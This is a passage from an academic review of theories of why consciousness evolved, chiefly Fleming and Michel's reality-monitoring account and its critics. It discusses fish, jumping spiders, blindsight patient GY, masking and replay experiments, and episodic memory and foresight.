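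Brains appear to use some of the same sensory machinery for perceiving and for simulating, as Hesslow's theory also assumes, so they could mistake a simulation for a perception. In Fleming and Michel's example, someone standing beside a fence imagines an aggressive dog jumping over it. The simulation is useful if it makes the person move away from the fence, but it would be harmful if it made them see a dog and start running. In the planner's formula, the simulated next state s′ must not overwrite the current state s.

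Fleming and Michel's solution is a reality monitor, a mechanism that assesses the brain's sensory signals and tags the ones that reliably reflect the world as it is now. The monitor forms a second layer of representation: the first layer might represent a dog in mid-air, and the second represents whether the first is reliable about the present. On their theory, percepts are conscious when the monitor has tagged them. The tag also gives them their influence over belief, which would explain why people with blindsight never insist that the things they respond to are really there.

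The theory could also explain why experience is so orderly. When people watch a rapid stream of pictures, researchers can still detect a picture in their brain activity up to a second after it appeared, by which time several others have followed. The brain represents several pictures at once, but people presumably feel they see one at a time. A monitor that selects a single coherent set of signals would produce this result.

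The same monitor could solve a second problem, which Fleming and Michel name after Hamlet. A fish with a predator at two body lengths has to act at once, but an animal that can see for hundreds of metres could go on gathering evidence until it was too late, so it needs a way to decide when it has seen enough. Fleming and Michel suggest that the monitor stops the gathering of evidence once a signal is reliable enough, and some evidence suggests that confidence plays this role in people. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) designed a visual task in which people were equally accurate in two conditions but more confident in one. When participants could take a second look, their decision to do so depended on their confidence and not just their accuracy.

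This leads to a prediction that nobody seems to have tested. If the brain plans only after the monitor has settled on an interpretation, bursts of replay, the rapid reactivation of place sequences that may serve planning, should begin only once the animal is confident about what it is seeing. Windows should also be longer when the signals are poor, as in fog.

### Unconscious simulation and vivid imagery

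Fleming and Michel accept that, on their theory, the simulations should be largely unconscious, and they think this is plausible. Replay runs through a whole route in under 200 milliseconds, and if people experienced every burst, the bursts would constantly compete with what they were seeing. On their view, the rat at the fork may be conscious of the path and the hedge while it compares the routes unconsciously.

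But people do experience some of their simulations. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door may picture turning it on its side. Fleming and Michel say this happens when the monitor tags an imagined signal as though it reliably represented the world. The mind at first treats the image as real, and then other information overrides it.

Some evidence fits this account. When people look for a very faint pattern while imagining one, the seen and imagined signals seem to add together, and the total affects whether they judge the pattern to be real. Researchers have also linked unusually vivid imagery to hallucinations. On this account, people who have no visual imagery may be better at telling the real from the imagined.

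The account works better for faint patterns than for objects such as couches. A person can picture a couch in detail for a minute or more without being tempted, even briefly, to walk round it. Fleming and Michel could reply that the override is too quick to notice, but the person would still be conscious of a couch without believing it is there. The tag would then fail to do what it was introduced for, which was to explain why people believe what they consciously experience. Fleming and Michel also leave open how much the usefulness of imagery depends on its being conscious.

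In *No consciousness without continents*, one of 34 commentaries the journal published in June 2026, MacIver and Dombeck welcome the theory as testable and agree that a land animal must separate the real from the hypothetical to survive. But they object that it doesn't explain conscious planning, which they think is important for humans and perhaps for other animals. A person working out how to get a couch upstairs is planning consciously, and the theory treats that experience as something close to a monitoring error. Shepherd, in *Functions of consciousness*, is more sympathetic and considers how the account might extend to mental imagery and to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are.

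### A primitive self from the same problem

Before Fleming and Michel, Hills and Butterfill (2015) also built a theory on the need to separate actual events from simulated ones. *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* uses this need to explain the origin of a sense of self. Autonoetic consciousness is the psychologist Endel Tulving's term for awareness of oneself as existing through time, from a personal past into a personal future.

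Hills and Butterfill start from the claim that animals search their memories much as they search for food. A nematode worm that has just lost its food turns sharply and often, which keeps it near the place where the food was. Half an hour later it moves in straighter lines and explores farther away. People naming all the animals they can think of do something similar, listing a cluster of related animals before jumping to another. In one experiment, people first searched for hidden resources on a screen and then made words from sets of letters. Those who had found the resources in clumps went on to search each set of letters as if it contained more words. Hills and Butterfill suggest that evolution adapted an old mechanism for searching the world for use in searching memory.

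They focus on cases in which an animal explores a route internally, using much the same processes it would use to explore it physically. In the simplest design, which they call the naive inhibition model, the animal holds back its movements while it simulates, then releases them and acts, much as Hesslow describes.

Simulating an action can mislead the animal, because the processes that guide real actions also update its records. Suppose it simulates going to a berry bush and eating the berries. Its brain would then register that it was no longer hungry and that the bush was empty, and it would stay where it was. If it simulated meeting a predator, it might go on behaving as though the predator were there.

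Hills and Butterfill therefore add three processes. The first separates the simulated animal from the actual one, as if by making a copy. The second runs the simulation and applies all its consequences to the copy. The third merges the useful results back into the actual animal's records, and should keep the information that there are berries on the left-hand route but discard the information that they are gone.

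Hills and Butterfill describe each simulated journey as a coherent series of points of view, which they call a q-self (q for query). One point of view is different because the animal's survival depends on it, since eating there actually feeds the animal. By treating that point of view as special, the animal distinguishes itself from its simulations. They call the result a primal self, or p-self. The p-self need last no longer than the simulation, and it doesn't require the animal to think of itself as having a past or a future.

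Both theories start from the same engineering problem, but Fleming and Michel's monitor labels a percept as real now, whereas Hills and Butterfill's animal labels a point of view as its own. The second idea goes further than the argument strictly allows. Hills and Butterfill say that the p-self is, in a minimal sense, a subject of experiences, because the merging process has to distinguish the p-self's experiences or rewards from the q-self's. But the process would work the same way on records that nobody experienced. Keeping the actual situation apart from trial copies of it is bookkeeping, which a navigation program does whenever it compares routes while tracking where the car is.

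### Whether conscious vision is slow

Several commentaries on Fleming and Michel dispute their first premise, that consciousness is slow. Postdiction shows that a later event can change what people report about an earlier one. This supports the premise only if each percept becomes conscious at a single moment and cannot change afterward. Critics reject that assumption and propose that people become conscious of a stimulus quickly but roughly, then revise the experience as more information comes in. Detecting that something has moved takes less time than working out its exact shape, so different features may reach consciousness at different times.

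Fleming and Michel anticipate a version of this reply, in which people briefly experience the original stimulus but have lost access to it by the time they report it. They call it ad hoc, because one could say the same about any stimulus that people deny seeing. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target appeared on the left and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, so that it seemed to glide across. On half the trials it appeared on the left twice, so nobody could predict the motion. Some people had to respond when the target seemed to pass the midpoint and others when it seemed to reach the end. If people first saw the target at the end and only afterwards filled in the motion, they should have responded sooner to the end than to the midpoint, but they responded equally fast to both.

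Turner et al. answer that "timeline" models of perception predict the same result. In these models, the brain keeps a running estimate of both the recent past and the present, and revises all of it whenever new input arrives. The second flash would update the estimates of the midpoint and the endpoint together. Turner et al. therefore think it is too early to say which account is right.

Some evidence also suggests that people can use the early version before it disappears. In experiments by Lachter and Durgin, a second shape followed a target closely enough to hide it. People were much better at detecting the target when they had to answer quickly than when they took their time, which suggests that the information was available for a moment and then lost. Fleming and Michel could say that the quick answers came from unconscious vision. But researchers disagree about whether unconscious vision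 can guide actions like these, so they would need independent evidence for that claim.

The premise is weaker than it appears. Postdiction shows that the final version of a percept can take 400 milliseconds or more, but it leaves open whether there was an earlier conscious version. If there was, conscious vision could also guide quick reactions, and a short visual range would no longer be a reason to think that an animal lacks conscious vision. The argument for a reality monitor would still hold, because a planner has to distinguish its simulations from its percepts however long the percepts take to form.

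### Whether planning can be unconscious

In *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn dispute a later step, arguing that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. If they are right, Fleming and Michel have to say either that perceptual consciousness serves conscious planning or, as Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn think, that it serves something else. The first option would return Fleming and Michel to something like the rehearsal view, which their account of unconscious simulation was meant to replace.

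Part of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. Fleming and Michel distinguish effortful deliberation, which they agree is conscious, from rapid, intuitive planning that takes a fraction of a second. Their main candidate for the rapid kind is replay. But a burst of activity that represents a route counts as planning only if the brain uses it to compute what the route would lead to and then chooses accordingly. Until someone shows this, Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn can accept the recordings and deny that they show planning.

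In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig object from the opposite direction. They say that model-based computation, reality monitoring and deciding when to stop gathering evidence can all run without consciousness, so the theory may leave consciousness epiphenomenal, with no effects of its own. Fleming and Michel's evidence on postdiction comes partly from Herzog's own research.

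Fleming and Michel can reply that being conscious just is being selected by the monitor, the same kind of reply Gutfreund considered about the antelope's terror. But a brain could mark its reliable signals in many ways, and their theory, which explains access better than it explains experience, does not explain why this way should feel like anything.

### Fish

Fleming and Michel conclude that if conscious vision is for planning over long distances, most fish should not have it, especially fish of the open ocean, which live in water with little clutter. They also predict that fish should not be susceptible to the long-lasting postdictive illusions, because fish have no use for such a long window. This prediction would be very hard to test.

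Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, replies that the things that matter to fish are often far enough away to give them more than 450 milliseconds to respond. A simple calculation supports this for clear water. A predator approaching at 2 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to cover 5 metres, so a fish that notices it at that distance has about two seconds left after the first 450 milliseconds. Allen concludes that if reality monitoring is an important function of consciousness, it probably evolved well before vertebrates came onto land.

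Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, accept that conscious vision is too slow for escaping an ambush but think that Fleming and Michel give such emergencies too much weight. Animals also have to find shelter, move between feeding places and deal with others of their kind. None of this has to happen in half a second, and a shark stalking its prey also has time to look. Browning and Veit also point out that fish have other senses that reach well beyond the range of their vision, including hearing, the detection of electric fields, and the lateral line, a row of organs along the body that registers vibrations in the water. Since reality monitoring could work with any sense, a fish with unconscious vision might still be conscious of what it hears.

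There is direct evidence that some fish behave flexibly. Groupers hunt with moray eels and signal to them where prey is hiding in the reef. Gobies that live in tide pools can jump from one pool to another, and experiments indicate that they form a map of the area and can learn where the pools are from a single exposure. This bears on MacIver's argument as well as Fleming and Michel's. A pool, like a berry bush, stays where it is, so a goby that remembers where the next pool is does not need to see it. Planning of this kind could therefore have evolved without long-range vision.

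Fleming and Michel discuss both cases. They treat reefs and tide pools as exceptions because these are cluttered like habitats on land. They also make exceptions for dolphins and whales, which echolocate over long distances, and possibly for archerfish, which shoot down insects above the surface. The exceptions are reasonable, since the theory is about range and clutter, not water as such. But they make the historical claim much less dramatic, because if a reef is enough, conscious vision could have evolved in the sea.

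In *Conscious vision in fish*, Jablonka and Englander argue from what biologists know about fish cognition and evolution that most fish probably have conscious vision. Jablonka developed the learning-based marker of consciousness with Ginsburg, and by that standard consciousness began long before any vertebrate walked on land.

In their reply to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel discuss senses other than vision and the behaviour of aquatic animals. They still hold that sensory horizons, the distances at which animals can detect changes around them, strongly constrain theories of consciousness and generate new hypotheses to test.

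### Jumping spiders

Jumping spiders pose the opposite problem because they live on land, hunt by sight and have excellent eyes, but their brains are tiny. *Portia*, a genus that preys on other spiders, often approaches them by a roundabout route and loses sight of them on the way.

Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including several of *Portia*. Each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one with prey and one without. The boxes were too far to reach by jumping, and water surrounded the tower's platform. The spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two winding walkways. Sometimes it had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

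The spiders must have used something they learned on the tower, because there was nothing to see once they had left it. Habit does not explain their choice well. But a spider could succeed without simulating the journey. It might visually trace the walkway back from the prey, remember where the walkway began, and head there. This would be flexible and would use a representation of something out of sight, but it would not require the spider to simulate a series of future events. The experiment gives good support to the first step in the inference from planning to consciousness, some to the second, and little to the third.

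One of the commentaries on Fleming and Michel argues that their theory implies that jumping spiders monitor reality and are conscious, and asks whether this has to be so. Fleming and Michel could accept the implication or deny that the spiders simulate anything. They cannot easily appeal to the size of the spiders' brains, because their argument does not depend on brain size.

### Starting from evolution

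The disputes about fish and spiders are hard to settle because nobody has an independent way to tell which of these animals are conscious. Mazor warns in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* that the field may end up producing theories that justify what people already do, because claims about experience in other creatures are often untestable and people attach moral importance to them. The worry applies readily to a theory that implies most fish do not consciously see, since people catch and eat fish in enormous numbers. This is a reason to ask for better evidence before relying on the theory, though it does not make the theory false.

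de Weerd and Dung raise a more general objection to what they call evolution-first approaches. These treat evolutionary considerations as the primary basis for judging hypotheses about what consciousness is, what it does and which animals have it. Their main example is the work of the philosopher Walter Veit, who holds that consciousness began with evaluation, which makes his position a relative of the felt-value view. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, defends his "bottom-up" approach against de Weerd's criticisms and clarifies what it involves.

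The literature on sensory horizons gives de Weerd and Dung some support. Fleming and Michel argue from the demands of life on land that conscious vision evolved recently. Veit and Browning argue from the wider range of decisions that animals face that consciousness is much older. Both accounts are coherent and describe real problems that animals had to solve. Choosing between them depends on whether solving those problems requires experience, which the fossil record and simulated chases do not show.

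The objection applies less to Fleming and Michel than to Veit, because they begin with experiments on people and turn to evolution afterwards. Their claims about human vision and planning could be true even if they are wrong about fish. But to extend those claims to other animals, they must assume that processes that are unconscious in humans are also unconscious in those animals. They defend this as the simplest hypothesis. The assumption is the negative form of the fifth step of the inference and needs the same kind of support.

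## Human experiments on planning with and without awareness

The fourth step in the inference from planning to consciousness depends on human experiments, because only people can report whether they experienced a stimulus or a simulation.

Planning might require consciousness in two ways. When a driver passes a sign saying that the bridge ahead is closed and takes another road, the driver may have to see the sign consciously to use it in a plan, and may also have to work out the detour consciously. On the reality-monitoring view, the input to planning must be conscious, but the planning itself mostly need not be. The rehearsal view depends on the planning being conscious too. Most experiments test the input, because researchers know how to hide a stimulus from awareness but not how to hide a train of thought.

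Researchers usually hide a stimulus by masking it. They show it for a few hundredths of a second and then show a pattern in the same place, and people say they saw only the pattern.

### Avoiding a word one has not seen

A masked stimulus's effect on what someone does is, by itself, little evidence of planning, since the stimulus might only trigger a habit. Exclusion tasks address this problem by putting habit and instruction in conflict. A screen flashes a word such as *referee*, then the letters *ref*, which the person may complete with any word except the one just shown. People easily avoid the word when it is clearly visible, but when it is masked, they use it more often than they would by chance. The flash has made *referee* come to mind more readily, but they do not know that it is the word to reject.

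The psychologist Larry Jacoby (1991) set out the logic in *A process dissociation framework*, a paper on memory. His method adds an inclusion condition, in which people try to use the word. Let C be the probability that they can control their use of it, and U the probability that it comes to mind automatically when control fails. Then:

Inclusion = C + (1 − C)U

Exclusion = (1 − C)U

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. If people produce the word 60% of the time when they should and 20% of the time when they should not, C is 0.4 and U is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The calculation assumes that control and automatic influence are independent. Because C measures control, treating it as a measure of awareness requires a further assumption.

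Exclusion requires very little planning, because the person only has to apply one rule to one stimulus, not follow a branching tree of outcomes. But someone who cannot use a stimulus even this flexibly could hardly use it in a plan.

### The patient GY

GY, the most studied person with blindsight, lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has no vision to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. Yet when researchers make him guess about things on that side, he is often correct.

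In *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008), Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped pattern in either the upper or the lower part of his visual field and asked him to report the opposite location. He could do this in his normal field, and he improved as the contrast of the stripes increased. In his blind field he tended to report the real location, and he did so more often as the contrast increased. At high contrast he chose the real location there 62% of the time when told to avoid it and 64% of the time when told to report it. The instruction made almost no difference, so Jacoby's formula, which estimates conscious control (C) by subtracting the first rate from the second, gives a C of 0.02.

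GY made more errors as the contrast of the stripes increased, so a stronger stimulus had more influence on him, but in the wrong direction. If he had simply failed to detect the stripes, he would have been right about half the time at every contrast.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that GY sees the stripes consciously but poorly, and that people with blindsight are very reluctant to describe what they have as seeing. In the exclusion task, GY might therefore sensibly choose the location with the stronger signal unless he is sure that he sees the stripes, in which case he would choose the other location. Because he is hardly ever sure, he would behave much the same under both instructions.

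Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, shows how large this effect can be. It separates a person's sensitivity, d′, from their criterion, c, which is how strong a signal has to be before they say that something is there. A person with a c of 0 has no bias towards yes or no. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 2 will say yes to only about 11% of the stimuli. If they are asked instead which of two intervals contained the stimulus, they only have to pick the stronger signal, and they will be right about 86% of the time. The same person can therefore seem nearly blind on the first test and sighted on the second, even though their vision hasn't changed. Phillips reports that Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion at about 2 when he had to say yes or no, and about 0 when he had to choose between intervals.

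GY's answers also depend on the wording of the question. When Stoerig and Barth asked him to press a button whenever he saw something, he almost never responded to lights in his blind field. When they asked him to press whenever he was aware of something, he responded to lights in large parts of it.

One result fits Phillips's account less easily. With stationary stimuli, GY was more sensitive when choosing between intervals than when answering yes or no, even after Azzopardi and Cowey had allowed for his criterion. Phillips answers that an unstable criterion would make GY look less sensitive on the yes-or-no test. That may be right, but it complicates his account.

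On either reading, GY had information about the stripes that he could not use flexibly. Persaud and Cowey think he lacked conscious vision of them. If Phillips is right, GY had conscious vision and failed anyway, so the experiment does not show what happens when experience is missing. GY is also only one man, and his brain reorganised considerably after a childhood injury.

### A version for monkeys

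In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2021), Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues used the same logic to look for unconscious vision in animals. They first tested 36 people on a task they describe in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (2021). A star appeared at one of two treasure chests on a screen, and the reward was always in the other chest. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When the star lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds before a mask replaced it, people said they had not seen it and chose correctly less than half the time. Monkeys also learned the rule with visible stars, but with brief ones they chose correctly on only 43.5% of trials and did not improve over hundreds of attempts.

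The result below 50% shows that the brief stars reached the monkeys' brains and pulled their choices towards the wrong side. A result at 50% would not have shown this.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about awareness. In another version of the task, which Hampton describes in *Animal consciousness*, monkeys and people had to look away from the star, and both learned to do so when it appeared for 250 milliseconds. Hampton asks why anyone should need consciousness for this when people can learn the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously. He also disputes the claim that the experiment shows a double dissociation, the pattern usually taken as the best evidence for two separate systems. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour, but the experimenters varied only the star's duration, in one kind of task.

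Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, calls the argument circular, as part of his broader objection to judging whether other species are conscious by what accompanies consciousness in humans. He suggests that a stimulus may have to be conspicuous enough to enter working memory before it can override a reflex. People are also conscious of such stimuli, but a monkey could hold them in working memory without experiencing them.

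### Learning from masked cues

*Subliminal instrumental conditioning demonstrated in the human brain* (Pessiglione and colleagues, 2008) reported that people could learn from cues they did not consciously see. Masked symbols indicated whether taking a gamble would win or lose money, and people came to gamble more often after the winning symbols. This would be habitual learning of the kind the caching rule describes, with no awareness of the situation s.

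Later work has mostly contradicted this finding. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) argue the opposite in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*. Learning from an unseen cue is hard in this task because, as Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) point out, the brain has to connect information across a long interval and from different senses.

*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) tested whether people can learn from masked stimuli and whether they can respond to masked stimuli they already know. Participants tried to learn which stimuli to approach and which to avoid, once with the stimuli in plain view and once with them masked. After each round they had to respond to masked stimuli only. They learned nothing in the masked round. More surprisingly, they could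 not respond accurately to masked stimuli even after learning about them in plain view.

*Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* reports another experiment, one close to a human devaluation test. After people had learned which stimuli were worth responding to, the experimenters changed the value of some of them. With visible stimuli, people were more accurate when their old habit still gave the right answer than when it did not, so habit was influencing them. With masked stimuli, they did no better than chance, and their errors were not biased towards the old habit.

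These results are a problem for Fleming and Michel, whose argument depends on unseen stimuli being able to drive habits but not enter into plans. If a masked stimulus cannot trigger even a well-practised habit, its failure to support planning is not evidence that planning in particular requires awareness. All learned action may require awareness, or masking may leave too little signal to guide any learned response, even though a flash can still attract attention, as the star did.

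### Two steps of arithmetic

*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) comes closer to the second question, about the planning itself. People saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and judged whether the result was larger or smaller than five. The task resembles a plan in that the second step has to work on the output of the first. In the planner's formula, the computation likewise has to reach s′ before it can evaluate what follows.

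Even with visible digits, people started the comparison before they had finished the addition, and at first they compared the original digit. Someone who saw a 4 and had to add two would therefore first lean towards "smaller", although the correct answer is "larger". With masked digits, people could still do each operation on its own better than chance, but they could not do the two in sequence. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining operations depends on conscious control.

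This is probably the best experimental evidence for the rehearsal view, because a simulation of more than one step has to use the result of each step in the next. But Sackur and Dehaene hid the input digit, not the arithmetic. Chaining also weakens an already weak signal. If each of two steps is right 65% of the time, and an error in either one reverses the answer, the final answer is right when both steps are right or both are wrong. That happens about 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), which is hard to tell from guessing in a small experiment.

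A partial answer is that people could guess the digit with some success, so they could have consciously done the sum on their guess. That would have improved their chance of being right, and they apparently did not do it. But they may not have thought of it, or may not have trusted a guess about something they believed they had not seen.

### Replay in people

Replay is the best candidate for unconscious planning. To look for it in people, researchers record the brain activity that each of several pictures produces and train a program to recognise the patterns. They then search for these patterns in recordings made when no picture is on the screen. If the pattern for one picture tends to follow the pattern for another after a fixed short delay, the brain is probably running through the pictures in order.

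In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for rearranging sequences and then showed them new pictures in a scrambled order. They recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. While the participants rested, their brains replayed the pictures in the order the rule implied, about 50 milliseconds apart. The participants had never seen the pictures in that order, so the replay did more than repeat their experience.

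In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, Eldar, Lièvre and colleagues (2020) recorded people during a task in which the layout and the rewards changed. Those who adapted their choices more flexibly replayed more sequences during the task, and this replay was associated with changes of plan. The result fits the idea that replay computes where options lead, but it is only a correlation, because the study did not block replay to test whether planning suffered.

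Neither study asked people whether they experienced the sequences. Fleming and Michel infer from the speed of replay that it is unconscious, and they cite *Replay in Human Visual Cortex is Linked to the Formation of Successor Representations and Independent of Consciousness* (Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues, 2024). In that study, people looked at pictures whose order followed a hidden pattern of probabilities while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded their brain activity. fMRI tracks blood flow, which changes slowly, but researchers can still detect a fast sequence from the order in which its traces rise and fall. During short pauses in the task, activity in the visual cortex replayed sequences that reflected the hidden pattern, and this did not depend on whether people had become aware of the pattern.

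In that title, "consciousness" refers to knowledge of the order. A person could be unaware that a picture of one animal tended to follow another and still have a fleeting image of both during the pause, or could know the order perfectly and experience nothing when the brain replayed it. The study therefore shows that replay does not need conscious knowledge of the structure it reflects, but it does not show that the replay is unconscious. It also does not answer Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, because the task involved no plan and people were only learning what tends to follow what.

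A direct test would be to interrupt people just after a burst of replay, ask what had been going through their minds, and compare their answers with those given at moments without replay. If the answers did not differ, that would be better evidence that replay is unconscious than its speed is.

### Deliberation without attention

In a much more famous line of research, psychologists claimed that people make complex decisions better when they stop thinking about them. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, had people read descriptions of four cars, one of which had more good features than the others. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. When each car had twelve features, those who had solved anagrams were more likely to choose the best one. Dijksterhuis and colleagues concluded that the anagram solvers had gone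 on deliberating unconsciously.

The effect has replicated poorly. A meta-analysis by Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2011) found a small overall benefit from distraction, but Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) found no advantage when they tested 399 people under the conditions that were supposed to suit the effect best. In their own meta-analysis, they traced the earlier positive results to studies with too few participants.

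The failure to replicate leaves no good evidence from this method that people decide better when distracted than when attentive, though it doesn't rule out unconscious deliberation. Even if the original result had held up, it would have had limited bearing on planning, because people had read every feature consciously and might have formed an opinion of the cars before the anagrams began. Adding up a car's features also doesn't require simulating a sequence of events.

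### Showing that someone saw nothing

Experiments with masked stimuli need evidence that participants were unaware of the stimuli, and this evidence is often weak. In *To look or not to look*, for example, participants located cues better than chance when the cues lasted 16 milliseconds, a duration common in subliminal studies. According to the paper, they may have been partly aware of the cues. Some people see "something" but can't tell what it was, and a yes-or-no question forces them to report this as either seeing or not seeing.

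Many researchers therefore test every participant's awareness and analyse only those who score at chance. Shanks (2017) explains in *Regressive research* why this is risky. If 100 people can all identify a masked stimulus 60% of the time, about 13 of them will score 50% or less on a 40-trial test by luck alone. These 13 will look unaware, but on a second test they will average about 60%. Any effect of the stimulus on their behaviour could therefore come from conscious perception that the first test missed.

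One remedy is to collect better reports, with graded visibility scales or confidence ratings. Another is to let people bet on their answers. Phillips describes a study in which GY detected stimuli correctly 70% of the time but bet well on only 48% of trials. Persaud and colleagues took this as a sign that he was not aware of the stimuli. Phillips replies that someone who dislikes losing money may bet low on a visual signal that is conscious but uncertain.

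*Measuring unconscious cognition* recommends another remedy, which avoids having to prove that awareness was zero. Researchers look for a manipulation that increases a stimulus's effect on behaviour while making the stimulus harder to identify. If the effect and identification accuracy both rose with the strength of a single source of information, they could not move in opposite directions. This is a stronger test than asking whether an effect survives when people say they saw nothing, and it does not require excluding any participants. Researchers have used it to study fast reactions, but published work on planning does not appear to include such a test.

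### Weak signals and the four views

Masking and brain damage weaken the signal that a stimulus produces in the brain, as well as removing experience of the stimulus. Ludwig (2023), in *The functions of consciousness in visual processing*, mentions this weaker signal as a possible explanation for failures that researchers attribute to missing awareness. A weak signal could be enough for a simple response but not for planning, whether or not the person experiences the stimulus.

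Researchers can try to equalise the signals from GY's two fields by showing faint patterns in his good field and strong ones in his blind field until he identifies both equally well. If he could then do an exclusion task only in the good field, a weak signal would be a less likely explanation for his failure in the blind field. It would still be possible, because equal scores can come from different kinds of vision. In Phillips's example, a colour-blind person and someone who cannot recognise shapes can be equally good at telling when a traffic signal means stop, but the first sees the light's position and the second sees its colour.

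Another approach keeps the stimuli visible and changes only how they look. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* describes an experiment in which people had to press a key on the side of the lighter of two patches. Two other patches, one light and one dark, appeared just beforehand and sped up or slowed down the response. A visual illusion could make the darker of these look lighter, but its effect on the response still depended on its actual contrast with the background. The signal was strong and people saw the patches clearly, yet their quick reactions did not follow what they consciously saw. This supports Fleming and Michel's claim that unconscious vision guides fast reactions. An equivalent test for planning would have people plan from a display that looks different from how it is, and check whether their plans follow its appearance or its actual properties.

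The results so far slightly favour the reality-monitoring view over the rehearsal view. People have trouble using unseen stimuli flexibly, and replay appears to run through sequences too quickly for people to notice each one. But the masked-learning experiments suggest that this trouble is not specific to planning, and Sackur and Dehaene's result still supports the rehearsal view. The rehearsal view is also compatible with replay if replay prepares for planning that is done consciously and more slowly.

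These findings hardly affect the felt-value view. In the learning experiments, the researchers hid the cues but left people free to enjoy winning and dislike losing, so nobody had to choose without feeling. The by-product view also survives, because its defenders can say that a signal strong enough to guide a plan is also strong enough to be experienced, and that the signal's strength, rather than the experience, makes the planning possible.

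## Mental time travel in people with amnesia or no visual imagery

Experimenters can mask the stimulus that prompts a plan, but not the imagined events that follow. However, brain damage has left some people unable to imagine their own future, and others say they have never formed a mental image. If the rehearsal view is right, both groups should plan badly.

### Remembering and knowing

Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, linked three kinds of memory to three kinds of consciousness. Procedural memory, which holds skills such as riding a bicycle, goes with anoetic (non-knowing) consciousness, in which a person is not aware of what the memory contains. Semantic memory, which holds facts such as Wellington being the capital of New Zealand, goes with noetic (knowing) consciousness. Episodic memory, which holds events the person lived through, such as a particular swim last summer,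 goes with autonoetic (self-knowing) consciousness, the awareness of oneself through time.

Remembering and knowing can be hard to tell apart from a person's behaviour. After studying a list of words, one person may recognise *harbour* because they recall seeing it and thinking of Sydney, while another simply knows that it was on the list. Both give the same correct answer. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, concludes that there is no necessary correlation between behaviour and conscious experience, which is a problem for research on memory in animals.

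Tulving holds that remembering, and therefore mental time travel, requires autonoetic consciousness. De Brigard rejects this in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* and argues that the construct of autonoetic consciousness lacks validity. Moreover, if episodic memory is defined as memory with autonoetic awareness, a person who loses one automatically loses the other, so the loss cannot show what function the awareness served.

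### Memory in the service of foresight

Tulving called the sense of subjective time an evolutionary frill, since other animals get by without it. Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, think it was much more useful. A memory can help an animal survive only by changing what the animal does next, so they argue that natural selection must have favoured every kind of memory for its effect on later behaviour. Episodic memory provides material for imagining particular future events.

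If episodic memory supplies parts for building possible futures, it does not have to preserve each past event intact. This would explain why it is such a poor record. Psychologists can easily create false memories in the laboratory, and episodic memories are the most vulnerable to amnesia.

Suddendorf and Corballis also point to links between remembering the past and imagining the future. Children begin to answer questions about both yesterday and tomorrow accurately at about age four. Depressed people who have trouble retrieving specific memories also have trouble imagining specific future events. These findings suggest that memory and foresight share mechanisms, though they do not show that selection favoured those mechanisms for their use in foresight.

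In the same paper, Suddendorf and Corballis compare mental time travel to putting on a play. A woman preparing for a job interview next week, for example, needs a stage, which is a working memory that can hold a scene other than the one in front of her. She also needs a playwright to recombine familiar elements into a new event, and actors, which are models of the interviewer and of her own future self. The set has to obey ordinary physics and belong to a particular time. A director tries out several versions, judges how likely and how desirable each one is, and arranges some practice. An executive producer gets her to study tonight instead of going out, and a broadcaster lets her tell a friend about the plan. Suddendorf and Corballis add that they do not mean a literal theatre in the brain, an idea that Dennett attacks.

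On this account, a creature can fail at foresight if any one part is missing, so failure is weak evidence about experience in particular. The review found some evidence that great apes have the "stage" component, but almost none that they have the recursive recombination required for the "playwright", and no evidence that animals deliberately practise for a specific event. In 2007 Suddendorf and Corballis concluded that mental time travel seemed to be unique to humans, but acknowledged that better experiments could change this conclusion.

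This argument, like MacIver's about vision on land, does not explain why the planning should be conscious. Because experience is private, Suddendorf and Corballis propose looking for mental time travel in voluntary behaviour that solves a problem before it appears. Researchers would first have to rule out chance, instinct, learned responses and general knowledge as explanations for the behaviour.

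### Two tests for animals

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis (1985), animals other than humans cannot act for a need they do not currently have. For example, an animal that has just drunk its fill should do nothing to secure water for tomorrow, although a thirsty one may look for water.

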